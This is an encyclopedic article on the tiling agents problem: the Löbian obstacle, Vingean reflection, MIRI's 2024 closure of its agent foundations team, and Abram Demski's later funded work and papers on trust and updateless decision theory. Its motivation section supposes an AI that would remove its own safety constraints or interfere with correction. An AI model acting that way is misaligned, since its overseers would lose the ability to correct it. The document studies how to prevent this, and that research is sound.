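# The return to tiling agents and reflective stability, 2024–2025

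## The tiling problem and the 2013 paper

The tiling agents problem in AI safety research is to determine when an agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent, will preserve given properties such as its goals or safety constraints. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The problem is part of agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what rational agents are and how they reason, with the aim of making AI safe. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, and Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, then returned to the problem independently.

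Suppose a program runs the valves of a chemical plant under one constraint: the pressure must never pass a fixed limit. The program may also replace its own planning code with faster code. The program that decides on the change is called the predecessor, and the resulting program is called the successor, even if they are the same system at different times. The constraint *tiles* if programs that have it will choose only modifications and successors that keep it, so that it repeats like tiles on a floor.

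An agent has a related property, *reflective stability*, if, given the chance, it would not change any part of how it makes decisions. Suppose the plant program works out the best valve setting and uses it 99 times in 100, but otherwise picks a setting at random. If it could edit its own code, it would delete the random step. The goal tiles because it survives the edit, but the program was not reflectively stable.

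Yudkowsky announced the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, in June 2013 in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Its aim was to describe agents whose decision rule approves the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. The motivation was that small risks accumulate over many self-modifications. If each modification carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a million modifications bring the total to about 63 percent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some such chance every time, whereas a proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the millionth theorem is as reliable as the first. Yudkowsky did not expect a realistic AI to work this way throughout, but thought something like proof might suit certain modifications at certain stages, since they would take place inside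 the highly predictable environment of a computer chip.

### The Löbian obstacle

The agents in the paper take an action only after proving that it is safe. Let T be the formal system in which an agent writes its proofs, and let Safe(b) be the statement that action b is safe. In the plant, b is safe if it keeps the pressure under the limit; the paper's condition is that b either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. The predecessor carries out b only after proving Safe(b) in T.

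Building a successor is also an action, so it too needs a proof. By reading the successor's code, the predecessor can establish that the successor will follow the same rule and do b only if T proves Safe(b). To conclude that b *is* safe, the predecessor also needs the principle "if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)" for every b. People who use T usually take this principle for granted, but Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, keeps T from proving it in general. By the theorem, a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if S is provable, then S" for a statement S only if it already proves S.

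The proof is short. Write □φ for "T proves φ".

1. Gödel's technique of self-reference supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ.
2. T can also prove that it proves this equivalence, and provability carries across implications. So T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Whatever has a proof provably has one, so T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2 this gives □L → □φ.
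4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. It then proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L. Having proved L, it can prove □L, and with step 4 it proves φ.

For the plant program, if T proved the general principle, it would prove Safe(b) for every action b, including opening all the valves at once. If T also proved from the plant's design that this action bursts a pipe, T would be inconsistent.

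Suppose the predecessor and successor both use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and code facts about the plant as facts about numbers. The predecessor can look for a PA proof that a single valve setting is safe, and act when it finds one. It can also prove that the successor will never touch a valve without such a proof. But it cannot infer "this will be safe" from "the successor will have a PA proof that this is safe", because that inference assumes that PA proves only truths. PA cannot even prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. The Löbian obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot give general trust to a successor that uses the same proof system.

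An obvious workaround is to give the predecessor a stronger system than its successor. PA+1 is PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. An agent using PA+1 can approve a successor that uses PA, but that successor can approve only something weaker than PA. A chain of agents that starts at PA+100, which adds such an assumption a hundred times, runs out of added assumptions after a hundred handovers. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because each successor must use a lower level, and every descending sequence of these levels (the ordinals) ends after finitely many steps.

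The loss at each step is a real loss of ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and every strategy eventually wins. PA+1 can prove this for hydras of all heights together, while PA can prove it only for each fixed height separately. Each generation of successors built this way would be less capable than the last, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve.

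Loosening the rule for action fails more alarmingly. Suppose an agent may take any "acceptable" action, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. Then "if T proves b acceptable, b is acceptable" is true by definition for every action b, so by Löb's theorem T proves every action acceptable. This happens even though the definition seems only to defer the need for a real proof of safety.

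### Two partial remedies and their costs

The paper contains two constructions in which the chain of trust continues indefinitely and no agent falls below a set level of deductive strength. Neither was meant as a design for a real agent's beliefs.

The first, later known as Marcello's Waterfall, starts from an endless series of systems T0, T1, T2 and so on, each of which trusts the next. In its plain form, T0 can prove that raising every index by one turns any of its own proofs into a proof in T1. Since T0 trusts T1, it then trusts itself, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore had system number *n* trust the next one only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. PA can check this condition by calculation for any particular *n*, but it cannot prove it for all *n* at once,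 because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. T0 can therefore no longer prove that raising the indices is always allowed, which avoids the inconsistency.

However, T0 also proves that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every *n*, and therefore that the condition fails for some *n*. An agent that reasons in T0 thus holds the strange belief that ZF contains a contradiction. There is also a practical problem, the procrastination paradox, which Demski (2015) described in *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes on the ideas discussed at a MIRI workshop. An agent that must eventually press a button can prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it. The successor reasons in the same way, and no agent ever presses the button. A modified version from the workshop, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids this problem.

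The other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds a number *k* to the language without telling the agent how large it is. The new axiom states that if *k* is greater than zero and the system proves φ, then φ holds with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. When the successor proves an action safe for *k* steps, the predecessor may conclude that it is safe for *k* − 1 steps, and the handover itself accounts for the remaining step. The system is consistent because the axiom holds trivially when *k* is zero, and if it can be satisfied for one value of *k*, it can be satisfied for the next. A mathematician outside the system can see that *k* may be arbitrarily large, but the agent cannot, and it is hard to say what *k* would mean to it. Demski noted that such an agent trusts itself on only a subset of its goals, though it escapes the procrastination paradox.

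By 2015, then, MIRI's researchers had answers to both textbook difficulties and were still dissatisfied. The workshop tried to pin down why by inventing harder tests:

- An agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and can infer that it once had a proof, but by Löb's theorem it cannot infer the theorem.
- An agent facing a hard decision watches an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, settle on an action. It would save time to do likewise. Parametric polymorphism lets the agent trust the copy about later decisions but not about this one.
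- A waterfall agent can trust slightly altered versions of itself but not itself as it stands, so it wants to rewrite its code every time it examines it.

One reader doubted that an agent should pass the copying test. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to take some action, no matter which, the agent might infer that the action was safe and take it. Demski then added the condition that the copy must have worked out the decision for itself.

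In December 2013 the logician Nik Weaver observed, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, that the obstacle can be avoided by forbidding the second agent to act, so that it only supplies proofs for the first agent to check. Weaver's own solution lets the second agent act. It adds to arithmetic a notion of a statement being "assertible", which is weaker than being true and in effect lets a system affirm its own soundness. Participants in the 2015 workshop considered a related proposal of Weaver's, in which an agent acts on "I have proved φ" exactly as it would act on φ. This solves the notebook problem but leaves the original obstacle in place.

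### Vingean reflection

The predecessor could avoid this problem if it could compute in advance everything its successor will do. It could then prove each action safe individually, without the principle that Löb's theorem rules out. Backward induction, the textbook method of planning from the last move to the first, works this way. But it excludes the case that matters, in which the successor is smarter than the predecessor. MIRI argued in its technical research agenda that if the predecessor can work out every action beforehand, the successor is in no way smarter.

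Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this observation the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds greater than their own. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about an agent whose particular actions one cannot predict, from general facts about how it decides. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win. In the 2013 paper's formalism, the principle becomes a syntactic rule that lets the predecessor prove things about *all* the successor's actions but not name any one of them.

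Nobody expects real agents to run on formal proof. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, acknowledged this but defended proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning; expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect the Vingean principle. The research agenda added that engineers already use formal methods when they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that many of the obstacles carry over to early systems of probabilistic logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves. The obstacle is therefore not confined to Peano arithmetic, or even to mathematics, but this does not settle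 whether an agent that reasons loosely, with probabilities, would run into it.

### The dispute over relevance

Commenters on Yudkowsky's announcement raised this question directly. The most persistent critic, Jonah Sinick, asked why anyone should expect the paper's model to resemble the AI people would eventually build. Sinick argued that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions. Sinick suggested that there might be ten billion candidates about as likely as the paper's, and guessed that the first general AI would be a collection of interacting specialised modules without a mathematically defined utility function. On this view, researchers would do better to wait until it was clearer what the technology would look like, and meanwhile to work on spreading rationality and concern for global welfare.

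Yudkowsky replied that Sinick had mistaken the purpose of the paper, which was to provide "a way, any way of just getting started", so that people could say exactly what the method failed to do. Yudkowsky compared this to chess, where a program that plays perfectly given unlimited computing power is far from Deep Blue, but someone who could not describe even that program would be confused about the game. Yudkowsky wrote that a list of five key properties the tiling design lacks would be enough to make the work worthwhile. Yudkowsky also argued that Sinick's reasoning would count against sixty years of AI research as well as the paper, since every program differs from every other, yet the ideas still carry over.

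The paper acknowledged two large gaps in its approach. One concerned probability. Separating an agent that proposes actions from one that verifies them requires conclusions that hold when new facts arrive. Theorems stay proved, but probabilities can fall. The other gap concerned limited computing power. An agent with finite resources cannot find the best option, and an agent that accepts any option above a threshold (a *satisficer*) has too weak a standard. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a third standard, that a program should rewrite itself when it can prove the rewrite is an improvement, but Yudkowsky considered it underspecified.

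A graduate student in machine learning, whom the others addressed as Jacob, asked why self-modification should be a separate subject when every learning program modifies itself all the time, and why it should require proof. He suggested bounding the risk of failure over very long periods with martingales, processes from probability theory in which each step towards failure is balanced by an equal chance of a step away from it. Fallenstein worked the suggestion out in detail and concluded that it mostly restated the problem, because it did not show how to build an agent with that property. Jacob answered that a restatement can lead to new approaches. Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from once circumstances changed.

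Sinick and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on what their disagreement was. Sinick thought that AI research as a whole had not yet produced a programme with a reasonable chance of reaching general intelligence, so he could not see how anyone could tell which safety work would apply to it. Later developments have supported the doubt about the model, since the leading AI systems have been trained neural networks, which do not act on proofs. That leaves Yudkowsky's more modest claim that a clear failure in a simple setting shows people where to look next, which researchers made some use of in the following years.

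### What researchers had built by 2018

Most of the effort went into probability, but some of the work continued to use logic. The wiki page *Tiling Agents* lists a May 2014 version of parametric polymorphism that uses infinite ordinals and an April 2015 draft on agents whose logic tolerates contradictions.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies agents that reason about one another. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a deterministic program that can predict the other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because one player would always want to switch. The paper gives every player access to an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. The oracle says whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than *p*, and it may answer at random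 when the probability is exactly *p*. A program can then ask about its own output and do the opposite without contradiction, because the oracle can answer yes half the time, and the program then outputs 1 half the time. Agents that use such an oracle to choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The theory removes the paradox by assuming perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power, and agents that can look up one another's probabilities do not need Vingean reflection.

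*Logical Induction* (2016) presents MIRI's method for reasoners with limited computing power to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It addresses *logical uncertainty*, which more computation could remove without any new observation. The method treats a statement's probability as the market price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits over time. This condition alone implies that the probabilities improve with computing time and that the system comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

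A logical inductor can also trust its later self, within limits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why the limits are necessary. Ideally, today's probability for a statement, given that tomorrow's will be at least 90 percent, would also be at least 90 percent. This fails for the statement "tomorrow my probability for this statement will be below 90 percent", which is false whenever the condition holds. The version that does hold gives today's inductor slightly imprecise access to tomorrow's probabilities, which is enough to block such counterexamples. This was progress for tiling, since Löb's theorem had ruled out general trust in a future self. But the result applies to beliefs, holds in the long run, and does not tell an agent which actions to choose.

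In 2018, a researcher who writes as Diffractor posted two attempts to move from beliefs to actions, one in June for logical inductors and one in August titled *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. The work on inductors met two difficulties. First, the actions of a later self may take too long to compute, so traders cannot find the right statements to bet on. Second, under the natural assumptions about utility, any finite stretch of actions matters less and less as time goes on. An agent then rates its own way of choosing about as good as any other for that stretch, so the statement that it prefers to keep its own way has almost no content unless one rescales the utilities. When *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed the field, the positive results still covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

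## The closure of MIRI's team and the funding of the work afterwards

Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main research years before MIRI dropped it. From 2017 to 2020 the institute put most of its effort into a different, engineering-heavy approach to making AI safe. By the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in that approach, and they spent the next two years looking for a better plan while supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale.

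The plan they settled on put policy and communications ahead of research, though in April 2024 MIRI was also "continuing to support various technical research programs". MIRI published the plan in January 2024 and summarized it in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to build very capable AI that does what people intend) in time. It had become somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a long time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023, were better than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and politicians and the public had taken the risk of human extinction more seriously than expected.

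Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and backed it within MIRI, but both had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or offering fiscal sponsorship, in which MIRI would have handled the money of an independent group that raised its own funds. MIRI explained its decision against these options only by saying that parting ways "made the most sense".

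MIRI did not close the team for lack of money. In December, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, after spending about $5.6 million in 2024. It repeated its judgement that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". But in a discussion of the fundraiser that MIRI (2025) held a year later, one employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to the way AI researchers discuss agency.

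The decision is still in tension with the new strategy, because a pause in AI development helps only if somebody uses the extra time, and a pause would make room for slow theoretical work. When a reader raised this in 2024, a MIRI staff member replied that the institute would continue to sponsor some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The staff member thought it good, on balance, that the work existed. So MIRI was deciding how to spend its own effort, and had not found that the tiling problem was misconceived or insoluble.

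### Demski's turn to public work

Demski had worked full-time on the team since 2017. In August 2024, a little over a month after losing the job, he described his situation in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He had lost much of his research time that year to the discussions that led to the closure, then to grant applications and job hunting. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly what he had been doing. He now named tiling as his main research programme.

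However, the way Demski worked was going to change. Years earlier, MIRI had made its research closed by default for fear of speeding up progress towards superhuman AI. Demski accepted that some work should be secret, chiefly work that could make AI more dangerously capable, but working under this policy had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He wrote that there was always an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secrecy slowed research considerably because outsiders couldn't respond to it, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

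He therefore planned to write more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the websites where much of the field's discussion takes place, and perhaps to write academic papers. He had also begun to hold some of his research calls as discussions that anyone could join.

### His former colleagues and AFFINE

The best documented of the other cases is Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician on MIRI's research staff who had worked on logical uncertainty. His research received its own funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and part of that money still passed through MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives money through the fund on the advice of a panel of evaluators that changes from round to round.

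Others looked for a shared organisation. One person who helped them had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the world should keep this kind of research ready for a time when AI could assist with it. After talking to the team, this person decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and could raise its own funds. This led to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. AFFINE received relatively little money, and individuals kept applying separately.

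The figures on how the money was distributed come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000, of which $1,392,000 depended on matching donations |
| Eisenstat's research | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| AFFINE | not listed | $244,000 in two grants |
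| James Payor | not listed | $210,000 |
| Demski, under his own name | not listed | not listed |

Payor is a researcher whose lemma Demski hoped could replace Löb's theorem in reasoning about cooperation. The fund did not name the people AFFINE's grants would support, but the training programme MATS lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE, so some of that money may have reached him. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six evaluators on the 2025 panel that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's total and $43,000 of AFFINE's. The published figures do not list each evaluator's recommendations separately.

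By 2026 AFFINE had become mainly a training venture. *AFFINE Event-Prep*, a funding request on Manifund, where donors give to individual projects, lists Mateusz Bagiński as creator and reports that AFFINE had just held a month-long seminar for thirty people in the Czech Republic. Demski was one of the mentors and gave a remote talk on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. In *AFFINE: A Retrospective*, the organisers wrote that they wanted participants to think about the foundations of alignment without having to produce anything within the month. They hope eventually to build a hub that supports several research organisations, which would come closer to what the former MIRI researchers needed in 2024. But the request was for two months' pay at minimum wage while the team prepared the next event, and it received a $10,000 donation.

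### How Demski paid for the work

Demski applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the summer of 2024. The fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) gave an extended deadline of July 1, when the team was leaving MIRI. He received a $10,000 "speculation grant", which is paid before the main evaluation and also qualifies an application for it. The fund then turned him down, in a round that gave away nearly $20 million. He also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing large-scale risks to humanity, and was still waiting for a definite answer in December.

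Meanwhile he had opened a Patreon account, which he did not expect to become his main income. The highest level was at first $50 a month, and readers told him this was too low because he would need hundreds of people paying it to make a salary. Someone promptly took a new $500 level, and another reader suggested adding a higher level whenever anyone bought the top one. By December the account was bringing in about $2,000 a month.

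That was a sixth of what he thought he needed. Demski worked out a budget for 2025 in a request he drafted for Manifund that month. He could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and proposed to charge 60 percent of that, or $124,800 a year for full-time work. Health insurance for himself and one dependent added $19,200, for a total of $144,000, which was less than 3 percent of what MIRI spent in 2024. He could manage on $100,000 with some compromises. With more money he might rent an office, since his current one took up half his bedroom.

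Demski did not post the request at the time because he found a private donor. Working out the tax questions around the transfer took about six months and involved legal fees, and they eventually chose to send the money through Manifund. He posted the old request there with a new goal of $100,000, the amount he expected from the donor. Grants and donations eventually covered 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he opened the project to contributions for 2027.

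The work continued after MIRI closed the team, but it had no secure funding for the first half-year and then depended heavily on one donor. The specialist fund best placed to judge the work had declined to support it, though it funded Eisenstat's research in the same round. The fund's announcement gives no reasons. It may have had doubts about tiling or about this particular application, or it may have preferred to spend the money on other work, so the refusal does not show what it thought of the problem.

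### The camp, the conferences and MATS

The new work was first organised through AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which small teams work on projects chosen in advance. In *Seeking Collaborators* (November 2024), Demski invited people to join him on the tiling problem. The aim was to develop decision theories inspired by updateless decision theory (UDT), which follows the policy that looked best before any observations were made, and to try to prove that these theories tile. The project ran from January 11 to April 27, 2025, and called for ten hours of work a week. Demski told applicants, "I am not being funded for this".

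Demski took on Hanna Gabor, Norman Hsia, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport. The four each worked ten hours a week for fifteen weeks, together equivalent to one full-time researcher. He met them individually and gave weekly lectures, which a few other people attended. As the camp ended, Demski announced in *Understanding Trust: Overview Presentations* (2025) that most of the group would keep meeting every Thursday, and he invited newcomers to a public presentation on April 24. The meetings were still going in January 2026.

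The lectures were supposed to become a public introduction to the subject, first as videos and then as a series of essays. This went slowly because Demski, who recorded most of the sessions, disliked listening to himself and so found it hard to edit the recordings or even check other people's edits. In January 2026 he began uploading them almost unedited, starting with two. He had more success with writing, and in November 2025 he published a post every day as part of Inkhaven, a writing residency.

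The more formal results went to ILIAD, a conference series for mathematical research on AI alignment. Demski had drafted a paper for the 2024 conference before the camp began and used it as teaching material. The students helped him improve it, and Hsia and Rapoport became coauthors. A second paper followed for the 2025 conference.

Demski had also applied to be a mentor at MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). The programme places new researchers with experienced ones for a few months. It did not accept him for 2025, but he was due to mentor there in the summer of 2026. His MATS page, *Abram Demski*, asks for people who can read and write proofs, and describes a candidate's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". He also explains that he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling something closer to what happens at the leading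 AI companies.

### Whether this was a revival

In the Manifund request, Demski wrote that he knew of no one else still working on tiling, apart from the students he was about to take on. He attributed this partly to a widespread belief that powerful AI would arrive too soon for such theoretical work to matter. Whether anyone else was working on tiling depends on how broadly the term is defined. Payor was working on a related question, and Demski had recently worked with Martín Soto on combining UDT with logical uncertainty, though they had published none of it. On any reasonable count, the programme in early 2025 consisted of one experienced researcher, four part-time students and a few regular visitors.

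Demski, the one researcher, was not committed to tiling full-time. He told prospective donors he was quite confident he would spend at least three months of the year on it. He gave a 75 percent probability to spending at least 60 percent of his time on tiling, and the same probability to spending at least 30 percent on nearer-term questions about language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

"Return" is also a better word than "revival" because Demski had never abandoned the subject. He first attended a MIRI workshop in 2012, wrote up the 2015 workshop on Vingean reflection and helped write the 2019 survey. In 2024 he also cited a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, which he credited to "Sam", presumably Eisenstat. The problem had been in the background of his work and now became its focus, and it moved from a closed institute into the open. Many of the ideas already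 existed but were unpublished, and his main aim for 2025 was to make some of them publishable.

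## Demski's work on trust and its two papers

When Demski announced the camp project in November 2024, he presented tiling as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can justifiably trust another. An agent that trusts its later self has no reason to restrict that self's choices. *Understanding Trust*, the paper he finished with Hsia and Rapoport in March 2025, gives an exact definition of trust. It treats an agent as a series of moments with one decision each. An agent trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other's decision given the chance. Any claim of trust is relative to a stated range of possible modifications.

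The definition works whether or not the two are the same agent, so the problem has four uses.

- The original use is AI systems trusting their own later versions. In his Manifund request, Demski argued that this matters even if developers never mean to let a system modify itself. If it would remove its safety constraints given the chance, they are "effectively in a fight with it".
- People need to know when to trust an AI. If they built one to a certain design, would they have cause to wish they had built it otherwise?
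- An AI should leave people free to correct it or shut it down, a property known as corrigibility. It would then have no more wish to interfere with their decisions than with those of its own future self.
- Tiling is also a test for theories of rational decision. A theory that recommends switching to a different theory is in some sense inconsistent.

Demski's theorems so far are about agents trusting themselves. He conceded in the same request that researchers could solve self-trust for agents with fully specified values and still learn little about when people can trust AI, which he regards as the actual safety problem.

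### A bargain that updating agents fail

Most existing decision theories fail the test, and "counterfactual mugging", a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, shows how. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates revises its beliefs based on what it sees, then picks the action that looks best. Once it has seen heads, it can no longer get the $100 and would only lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. Omega foresees the refusal and pays nothing on tails. This way of deciding does not tile, because if the agent thinks about this before the toss, it will want to turn itself into an agent that pays,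 a change worth up to $45 to it.

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, while evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the outcome. Both update in this way, and both have the same trouble with threats. A promise to retaliate can prevent an attack, but once the attack has come, retaliating only leaves the agent worse off, so an agent that updates will not do it.

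An agent that follows UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, doesn't update on its observations. It evaluates each action using its *prior*, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Such an agent pays the $10, so it gains nothing by editing itself.

### The simple theorem for UDT

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. On observing *o*, it takes the action *a* that maximizes E[u | "on observing *o*, I do *a*"], where u is the agent's utility and the expectation is calculated from the prior.

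This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is its second turn, and presses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. UDT 1.0 guesses what its other press will be. If it thinks that press has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, regardless of what it presses now, it prefers red and may get only $5. Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies, which list a response to every possible observation, and picks green both times.

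UDT 1.1 has a tiling theorem with a very short proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport mark some actions as self-modifying and attach to each a list of the responses it overwrites. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot may solder its own circuits or only pretend to. They find the *effective policy* by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart, writing in the responses it would have forced, and repeating until no self-modifying actions are left. The setting must be one in which this process ends in a single policy.

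The theorem requires one more assumption, Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, the environment can punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish tiling itself.

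Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. Policy Fairness implies that the two are worth the same. UDT 1.1 could have chosen the effective policy directly, so it never strictly prefers the self-modifying one, though it may be indifferent between them.

This does not meet the Vingean requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. UDT 1.1 settles every response in one enormous calculation, which leaves no later decision to trust. Demski called it trivial to trust a process whose output one already knows. The approach would help people trust an AI only if they knew what it would do in every situation that might arise. No powerful agent could plan this way in practice, because it would have to do some fresh thinking in each situation.

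### Trusting a decision before knowing it

UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it considers each response while still uncertain about the others. But it can fall into the button trap, which would give it a reason to change itself into UDT 1.1. The paper's first theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out the trap by assuming that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each single response in that policy also looks at least as good. The proof works, but the coauthors were dissatisfied because the agent's trust in itself rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, rather than on how it makes them.

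Their main theorem uses weaker coordination and more reasoning. It builds on an approach that Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen worked on as interns at MIRI. Suppose that at nine o'clock the chemical plant's program could patch its code to open a relief valve at noon. The proof compares making this patch with leaving the code alone.

1. By an assumption called Fine-Grained Fairness, patching is worth exactly as much as pretending to patch and then opening the valve at noon anyway.
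2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best available pair, made up of one action at nine that modifies nothing and one at noon.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the program expects to do at least as well if its noon self takes "whichever action belongs to the best pair" as it would if it could name that action now.
4. By Action Coordination, it is certain that this action is also the one that looks best at noon when considered alone.
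5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is certain that its noon self will take whichever action looks best by the rule of UDT 1.0. The condition about noon therefore adds nothing to what it already believes, and it can drop the condition. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action at nine, so the patch is worth no more than that.

A fifth assumption, Limited Self-Modification, lets each self-modifying action overwrite only one response. That response must belong to a different decision and cannot itself be a self-modification.

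This result is Vingean because at nine the program knows how it will choose at noon, but not what it will do. Action Coordination still excludes the button game by assumption, since the best pair there is two greens, while red may look better on its own. The authors also thought Faith in Joint Argmax came close to breaking the Vingean principle, because although the program need not know its noon action, it must estimate that action's value as well as if it did. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

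*Understanding Trust* also leaves a gap in its treatment of self-reference. The agent's expectations have to include statements about its own expectations. The known framework that allows this without contradiction, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013, cannot be run on a computer.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-like assumption. If the program's estimate falls short by at most ε, the same steps show that no self-modification is worth more than ε above the best ordinary action. The follow-up then argues that the shortfall averages out to zero for an agent that keeps learning, under further conditions on its beliefs and on how its choices depend on one another. An average is weak protection, because an agent tempted to modify itself only once in a million decisions may still make a change it cannot undo.

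The limit on self-modification is also severe. The coauthors expect that others can loosen it a good deal but not remove it, because a learning agent never observes the full consequences of permanently changing itself. Weaver had suggested in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that designers might restrict which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. Engineers could try to enforce that restriction, but Limited Self-Modification is an assumption about which actions exist at all, and a real system with access to its own code would not satisfy it.

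The authors describe their results as mathematical sketches. Peer review adds only a little reassurance. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers' account of the conference's first volume of nine papers, explains that they assigned each submitter two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

### Actions that might disrupt the agent

The second paper, *Communication & Trust*, written for ILIAD 2025, addresses a weakness that the coauthors had already pointed out. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class, and assumes that each is certain to work and has known effects. Real actions can't be separated so cleanly into those that modify the agent and those that don't. If the plant program raises the temperature in the control room, it may slow its own processor, although nobody would call this an edit to its code.

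In *Communication & Trust*, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. Self-modification is therefore no longer a special kind of act, and the agent can weigh the risk of damaging its later decisions along with an action's other consequences. Demski called the paper an incremental improvement. It makes the description of actions more realistic, which is a separate issue from the demanding self-knowledge that the earlier theorem relies on.

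### What changed since 2013

The agent in the 2013 paper did nothing without a proof, so the Löbian obstacle could keep it from approving even a good successor. Demski and his coauthors start from an agent that changes itself only if it has something to gain, and they look for conditions under which it has nothing to gain. Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so it does not block this approach. Armstrong did not prove a tiling result, and *Understanding Trust* was meant to supply one.

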